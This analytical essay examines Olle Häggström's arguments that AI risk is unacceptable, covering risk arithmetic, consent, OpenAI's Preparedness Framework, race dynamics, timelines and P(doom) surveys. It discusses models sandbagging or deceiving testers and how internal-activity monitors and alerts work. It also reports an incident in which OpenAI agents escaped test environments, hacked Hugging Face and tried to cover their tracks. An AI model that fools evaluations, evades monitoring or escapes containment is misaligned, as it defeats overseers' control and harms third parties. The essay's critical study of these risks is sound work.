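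He also warns against applying the limit to one model at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3 per cent, making extinction more likely than survival. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent would mean limiting each release to about 0.06 per cent.

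The total risk is lower if the risks of each release share a cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that today's alignment methods are badly flawed, and that each release has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if they are and no chance if they aren't. Each release on its own still carries a 2 per cent risk, but 35 of them together carry about 10 per cent, not 51. Every release that goes well is then evidence that the methods work. But if a company makes each new model so much more capable that it still carries the full 2 per cent risk allowed, despite its predecessors' good record, the chance of survival falls exactly as Häggström calculates, whether or not the risks share a cause.

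Aaronson never proposed an acceptable level of risk for each model, so the calculation isn't an objection to him. In a follow-up post in March 2023, he distinguished the risk he would accept from the risk he expected. He estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, so this figure also covers the whole race.

Aaronson, who was still at OpenAI at the time, thought it about as likely, or more so, that the race would play a central part in *saving* humanity, so he favoured continuing with extreme caution. He had worried about war and the climate long before he worried about AI, and he wanted to see whether AI could help. He also recalled the anti-nuclear campaigners, who felt certain they were protecting the world but, in his view, pushed it towards fossil fuels.

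His argument reveals a gap in the taxi story, because the passengers are safe while they wait and humanity may not be. But a halt can be temporary, so the relevant comparison is between developing advanced AI now and developing it later. Suppose that other dangers have a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation within a century. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, not counting the benefits lost in the meantime. If AI carries a 20 per cent risk, ten more years of safety research could easily reduce it by more than one point. If AI carries a 2 per cent risk, the delay would have to remove over half of it to be worthwhile.

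Häggström's argument depends heavily on the size of the risk, and this is its weakest part. He doesn't derive his double-digit figure, and he concedes that others may contest it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent in 2023, so Häggström's figure isn't eccentric, but Amodei's estimate is also a judgement.

Häggström responds that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. Makers of new medicines work under a similar rule. But he argues that no existing test could show that the risk from a powerful model is small, so for now his rule amounts to a ban. Aaronson's nuclear example suggests a danger in such rules, since a safety standard that nobody can afford to meet may leave people with something worse. Häggström can reply that a reactor accident, however bad, leaves survivors who can correct the mistake.

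A great advantage of the burden-of-proof argument is that it doesn't depend on the double-digit estimate. It works as long as nobody can show that the risk is below 1 per cent. A 1 per cent risk means 80 million expected deaths, and 1 per cent is not one of the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspect.

### Consent

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and Altman has not asked anyone for consent. But Häggström concedes that the medical rule does not carry over to large technical projects. If everyone affected had a veto, no such project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that without a veto, nobody can opt out, so it is wrong to speak of informed consent.

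Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead. This would require democratic elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand the subject, and he sees neither condition being met. He adds that the companies would need such consent even if nobody died, because their success would upend the labour market and every other part of society.

That last argument, from consent, would also count against many earlier technologies. Aaronson had asked who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars, all of which transformed society without a vote. AI differs because it carries a risk of extinction, so the argument is only as strong as the estimate of that risk. It is also unclear whose consent would count. An American election could restrain the American companies, but it would give no say to most of the 8 billion people whose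 lives are at stake.

OpenAI accepts much of the principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs. But he doesn't name a process or suggest that voters might decide whether the company should build superintelligence.

### Why he thinks the safety tests fail

The companies' main evidence that their models are safe enough to release comes from evals. Häggström's example is OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Testers rated a model's abilities as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously, which includes copying itself elsewhere and doing AI research. The model's overall rating was the worst of the four. Häggström grants that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is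 mostly because none had been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

His simplest objection is that users will put a model into more situations than any tester can try. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and the existing evals had not caught these failures. The company paused access and built new evals from what it had learned. This supports Häggström's objection, but it also shows that cautious internal use can reveal what tests miss, at least when the failures are mild enough to learn from.

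Häggström also objects that a model may deceive its testers. The results are trustworthy only if the model lacks either the ability or the inclination to cheat, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. He calls the procedure largely circular and so, strictly speaking, useless. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, as a research category. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these categories as risks that are poorly understood or that lack adequate tests. Häggström saw this as close to an admission that the tests do not work.

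"Useless" is too strong. A model that passes may have cheated, but if a model shows a dangerous ability, its developers have learned something. Developers can also look for evidence that does not depend on the model's answers, such as activity inside the network. These methods reduce the circularity but do not remove it, because someone still has to show that they work on a model that is trying to evade them.

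Finally, a company has to run a model to test it, and a model with extraordinary powers of persuasion might manipulate the testers. The company would therefore have to rule out that ability before running the tests designed to find it. Häggström had made a similar argument in 2023 about models that escape during training. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision, saying that it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and Häggström's argument gives him some support.

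OpenAI has moved towards Häggström's view on the danger of internal use in general. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model with a critical level of ability, even if the company does not plan to release it. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the attention to internal risks but criticised the sections on safeguards for hardly mentioning how certain the company has to be that the safeguards work. In August 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated outright that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

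Besides evals, OpenAI now describes three layers of protection: monitoring, alignment training, and security measures that limit what a model can access. In training and tests where its stronger models use tools, detectors inspect the network's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

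This is a better defence than the one Häggström attacked, since it doesn't rely on a model behaving honestly in a test. But a model that is good at hacking might do a lot in an hour. OpenAI also still judges the risks of its own models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

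### Why the companies carry on

If the risk is so plainly unacceptable, why do intelligent people go on taking it? Häggström rules out ignorance. Altman has named "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, Amodei has put a number on it, and both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Häggström suggests four other explanations and thinks that all of them contribute:

- They believe that if they don't build it, someone else will. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", much as Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project, had said of deep discoveries in science.
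- Each company thinks it matters for humanity that it gets there before the others. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.
- They have a macho "we can handle it" culture about solving alignment in time.
- They face short-term commercial pressure.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical about the risk but accepts part of this diagnosis. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way.

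Altman rejects what he calls a "caricature" of himself as a reckless leader interested only in growth, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026). In *Our principles*, he argues that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will share its power, and that OpenAI works for the second outcome. He also defends releasing models step by step as one safety strategy, so that society can get used to each level of ability before the next arrives. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to solve serious problems with governments before it proceeds.

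Learning step by step works as long as people survive each mistake and can correct it. Häggström's concern is the first mistake they do not survive, and Altman gives no specific answer to that in his essay.

The claim that someone else would build it anyway should be considered as a possible justification, not just listed as a psychological explanation. If a less careful company would take OpenAI's place, OpenAI's withdrawal might make the world more dangerous. Häggström answers that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is fair, but in that game a single player who starts to cooperate gains nothing unless the others follow.

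Some of the companies' own employees seem to see their situation this way. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

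## What does he want done, and how have his judgements held up?

Häggström also wants the US government to step in, but he thinks the companies should stop rather than just slow down. He doesn't expect them to do so unprompted, so he wants strict American regulation followed by binding international agreements, both backed by public pressure. He long expected AI development to be slower, but his judgements about its speed have held up well since 2023. His central judgement, that the risk of extinction is far too high, is much harder to check.

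### A halt, and for how long

In his talk at a symposium in Lund in May 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (Häggström, 2025), he said that society needed to pull the emergency brake on the most powerful systems so that alignment research could catch up. He named the races between companies and between the United States and China as the main obstacles. The political mood made things worse. At the AI summit in Paris that February, leaders had outbid one another with promised investments, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Polls seemed to show opposition to superhuman AI, so Häggström placed some hope in public opinion and asked his audience to help mobilise it.

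The following year he stood for parliament. RegleraAI.nu, a single-issue party founded by the AI safety engineer Axel Wennström, wanted Sweden to work for a global pause, and Häggström was second on its list for the September 2026 election. Häggström (2026) conceded in *Det nya enfrågepartiet med inriktning på att avvärja AI-apokalypsen* that the party was unlikely to reach the 4 per cent needed for seats. A vote for it would then be more like a signature on a petition, and he admitted that he had no decisive argument for using one's vote that way. People can voice opposition in a poll without giving anything up, and he evidently did not expect much of that opposition to turn into votes.

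The halt he wants has no fixed end. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, an essay of May 2026, Häggström describes a moratorium that lasts indefinitely or until someone has established guarantees that it is safe to go on. He sees three main ways for humanity to survive:

1. A technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower people.
2. Alignment turns out to be much easier than expected.
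3. People stop the race.

He argues that anyone who opposes working for the third is implicitly betting on the first two and should say how likely they think each is. Suppose an optimist gives the technical obstacle a 50 per cent chance and, if it doesn't appear, gives easy alignment a 90 per cent chance. That still leaves a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, five times the risk that the passengers in his taxi refused. His list leaves out the possibility that people keep badly aligned systems in check through monitoring and restricted access. That seems unlikely to work against a superintelligence, but it might work for long enough to matter.

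He would not automatically let the companies proceed even if they solved alignment. He also worries about concentrated power, about whether life would keep its meaning once AI can do everything, and about "gradual disempowerment". In Lund he illustrated this last worry with a study in *Nature* in which doctors who consulted an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. Where human involvement makes results worse, organisations have a reason to remove it, and those that keep people in charge out of idealism lose to their competitors. In the end people no longer govern society, even though no machine has seized power. These concerns are serious, but they make his demand much larger, because a government willing to wait for proof of safety might still refuse to wait until its citizens have agreed on what would give life meaning.

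### "The die is cast"

Adam Cwejman, the political editor of *Göteborgs-Posten*, described the political and market forces behind the race toward superintelligence in a podcast conversation with Häggström, and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström (2026) answered in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* that the obstacles to curbing it are real, but that nobody can call them insurmountable before trying to overcome them. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so people can still choose not to create it.

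Particular companies and governments make this choice, not "people" in general, and each may expect the others to carry on. Häggström's answer shows that a halt is possible, but a sceptic can grant that and still think it very unlikely. In the May essay he dismissed the idea that a halt is literally impossible as "fatalistic and self-fulfilling crap". In 2021 he had himself held the milder view that a halt was highly unrealistic, which is harder to answer.

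It has become harder to maintain that competition makes restraint unthinkable, because leaders of the competing companies are now asking for it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, accept outside evaluators on their premises, and coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist called for slowdowns the same month. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, considered the rush to agree a bad sign and the decision itself irrational. *Hugging Face*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, dismissed Amodei's proposal as unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI. Both calls were also for a slower pace, which is a long way from a halt.

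### China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 2024 report *Situational Awareness* that the United States should race to reach AGI as fast as possible. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would hold back only if an obviously superior America forced it to. Häggström praised the report as an inside view of the companies. But he called its combination of optimism about alignment and extreme pessimism about cooperation "super dangerous", and objected that Aschenbrenner had not explained either position well enough.

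Whether two governments could agree depends largely on what they believe about the risk. Suppose each values winning the race safely at 1, a mutual halt at 0 and extinction at −10. If its rival has stopped, a government that races on alone can expect (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of extinction, and this is negative once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that level, each side prefers to stop if it trusts the other to stop, so trust and inspection become the main problem. Below it, each side wants to race whatever the other does. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why Häggström puts so much effort into convincing people of the danger, and why Aschenbrenner would be right about Beijing if it thought the danger was small.

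A newer difficulty is theft. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Christiano warned that the leading companies' security is so poor that foreign adversaries could steal their research ideas and their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. If America halted, a thief could continue from where the Americans had stopped. But theft weakens the argument for racing just as much, since a rival could also steal each new advance from a country that cannot protect its lead. Christiano wants the companies to pause certain kinds of research until they have improved their security.

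In June 2026, Häggström wrote in his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that he was among those who had paid too little attention to the geopolitics of AI. His case for a deal with China still consists mostly of reasons not to rule one out.

### His timelines

In 2016, by his own account, Häggström believed the great AI transition was most likely at least decades away. His timelines began to shrink around 2019. Early in 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and realised he had to take seriously the possibility that it was only years away. He withdrew his advice against a halt at about the same time, and the shorter timeline gave him another reason to do so.

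Later in 2023, Häggström thought AGI would most likely arrive within a decade, though it might come the next year or take another 20 or 30 years. In January 2025 he wrote that timelines are inherently very hard to estimate, but that it is a mistake to infer from this that they are long. He was reacting to Sam Altman's post about AGI, which he took as a forecast that AI would begin to drive its own improvement that same year. He misread the post, or at least stretched it, because in the passage he quoted, Altman expected only that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

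In April 2025 he recommended *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, and in Lund he called it the best detailed forecast anyone had written. In the scenario, AI matches the best human AI developers in 2027. Companies put hundreds of thousands of copies of it to work and reach superintelligence within months. The story then splits in two, with human extinction by 2030 in one branch and a much better outcome in the other.

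He also cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It had estimated the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, doubling every seven months. On that trend it would reach about seven hours by November 2026. Häggström thought progress might be even faster, and he seems to have been right. In *What a crazy time to be alive* (Häggström, 2026), he noted that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had exceeded what METR's method could measure.

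*AI 2027*'s predictions about AI's role in AI research have held up too. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. In November METR reported that AI was greatly accelerating progress at the company. Häggström (2026) responded in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that the world is in very deep trouble unless someone pulls the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately". He cited the *AI 2027* team, who now judged events to be several months ahead of their scenario. They were assessing their own forecast, but most readers in 2025 had thought its dates too early.

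Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, worked out what METR's finding might imply. About a year's worth of progress had raised AI's effect on the speed of research from a modest boost to roughly a doubling. At double speed, the next year's worth of progress takes six months. If that doubles the speed again, the following year's worth takes three months, then six weeks, and 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. Cotra calls the calculation naive and expects limits to stop the process eventually, though only at a level far beyond today's AI.

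The result depends on the assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of progress. If each requires one and a half times as much as the last, the total is 24 months. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes six months and there is no runaway. Anthropic had also redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz (2026) collected several such revisions in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and noted that many sceptics remained. Häggström gave no date, but wrote in mid-November that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years".

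His forecast of AGI within a decade therefore looks good, with almost seven years left to run. He deserves limited credit for the rest of the range, since a forecast that allows for anything between one year and thirty is hard to get wrong. The term "AGI" has also become less useful. In Lund he said that people, himself included, had overused it. He argued that the important question is when AI becomes good enough at the things that bring power, since an AI could take over the world without being able to tie a shoelace.

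Häggström's clearest mistakes have been underestimates of AI. In 2025 he conceded, in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, that the AI chapter of *Here Be Dragons* had become very much out of date. In September 2026 he learned that Claude had solved the leading problem in percolation theory, his own field. The problem concerns a grid in two or more dimensions where each link between neighbouring points is kept with the same probability. Above a critical probability, an infinite connected cluster appears, and the task was to prove that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical value. Solving it had been his main professional dream since about 1993, and until May 2026 he had not seriously considered that a machine might solve it first.

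### What the survival of GPT-5 proves

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Häggström warned in *Ny Teknik* that people could not take their survival for granted. The release killed nobody, but this does not refute him, because he was warning of a risk. In the May essay he complained that even science professors confuse "X will happen" with "there is a risk that X happens".

But the safe releases so far are still evidence against a high risk. A pessimist might give every major release a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an optimist 0.1 per cent. Someone undecided between them should lower their confidence in the pessimist from 50 to 47 per cent after one safe release, and to 26 per cent after ten. A pessimist who never lowered their estimate after a long run of safe releases would be assuming that no experience could count against the warning. Häggström has a partial defence,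 since each new model is more capable than the last. His more specific claims are easier to test, such as his 2023 argument that a model could become dangerous before its developers release it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion. OpenAI initially treated it as a security problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, and that a research model available only inside the company was mainly responsible. The incident was the worst of its kind OpenAI had found.

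Häggström wrote four posts about the incident in July and August. In September he concluded that OpenAI could not control even its current agents and that its attitude to safety was very much insufficient. He described the agents as conspiring against their developers and trying to cover their tracks. He also recommended an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that describes three successive "secret AI civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI.

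Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, had already attacked that essay in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), calling it a mix of good and bad material that readers cannot separate. He took up a complaint by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing needed far better containment, but found Patel's language dangerously misleading. A month later, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he blamed the management and wrote that so-called rogue agents do what they are programmed to do.

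That last remark is wrong in the sense that matters, because nobody at OpenAI programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Marcus has better evidence for his criticism of the management. He cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. Häggström's complaint about OpenAI's attitude fits this report well. His claim that the company *cannot* control its agents goes further than the evidence, because an escape under careless supervision doesn't show that careful supervision would have failed.

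He doesn't need words like "conspiring" either, since the instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect such behaviour. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, notes that tests and expert assessments had suggested that leading models could carry out such attacks. The more important news was that models did it unasked, and before release, as Häggström had warned in 2023. On the other hand, people noticed the intrusion and survived it, which is how Altman expects society to learn.

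### Fifty experts and three mathematicians

On 11 November 2026 *Svenska Dagbladet* published the answers of about 50 researchers whom the reporter Henning Eklund had asked for their P(doom). Eklund defined this as the probability that advanced AI, before 2050, causes human extinction or "a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future". The answers varied widely. The Chalmers mathematicians Torbjörn Lundh, Johan Wästlund and Häggström gave the three highest, and Eklund asked them why.

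Häggström (2026) published their replies in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*. The post does not give his own estimate of the risk of extinction, which in 2025 he had put well into double-digit percentages. He denied that mathematicians generally see more clearly than others, but suspected that computer scientists judge this question worse because of their field's history. Funding for AI research collapsed in 1974–1980 and again in 1987–1993, the two "AI winters", and people afterwards blamed researchers who had promised too much. This created a taboo on speculating about future AI, which he believes survives in computer science departments although most of the researchers who lived through the winters have retired or died. People who never discuss AI more advanced than today's easily assume that progress is about to stop, which makes the risk look negligible.

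He admitted that his evidence for the taboo was "merely anecdotal". Even if the taboo exists, it explains only why computer scientists might be wrong, and someone still has to show that they are. A computer scientist could just as easily suggest that mathematicians overrate AI because they seldom have to make real systems work.

Wästlund thought the high figures came from a mathematical way of thinking. At school in the 1980s he had written a short program that played five-in-a-row. It scored each empty square by how well a move there would help its own line or block the opponent's, and took the best one. It never looked ahead, yet it surprised him and his classmates, who would have said that the game took planning and a will to win. He concluded that people underestimate what simple calculations can produce until they have seen it. Nobody has seen a robot gather materials and build a copy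 of itself, but John von Neumann and John Conway long ago used simple grid worlds called cellular automata to prove that machines can reproduce.

He also conceded that the three colleagues may have influenced one another. If six of the 50 had been Chalmers mathematicians and the ranking were random, the chance of their taking all three top places would be about one in a thousand. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, even though Eklund noticed the pattern only afterwards. But the three are friends who have talked about AI for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

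At the other end, Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero. According to *Svenska Dagbladet*, his reason was that nobody has clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get round safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways that people cannot control. Häggström replied that the Hugging Face incident had shown all this, and that zero would not follow anyway. A football team's chance of winning on Monday is not zero just because nobody has clearly shown that it can win.

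The second reply is plainly correct, and Häggström, a statistician, had made the same point in 2024. OpenAI had given 100 biologists tasks relevant to making biological weapons. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did somewhat better, but the company stressed that the difference was not statistically significant. Häggström objected that significance tests guard against announcing an effect that doesn't exist, whereas in risk analysis it is worse to miss a real one.

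People can also arrive at a low figure without Papapetrou's reasoning. The columnist Mikael Gullström, who distrusts the whole exercise, observed in *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers were warning of extinction in the same week that the company prepared a record stock market flotation, and that hundreds of experts disagreed with one another. Their disagreement is a good reason to doubt any single number, including Häggström's, but it doesn't justify choosing zero, because people who don't know how large a risk is can't know that it is small.
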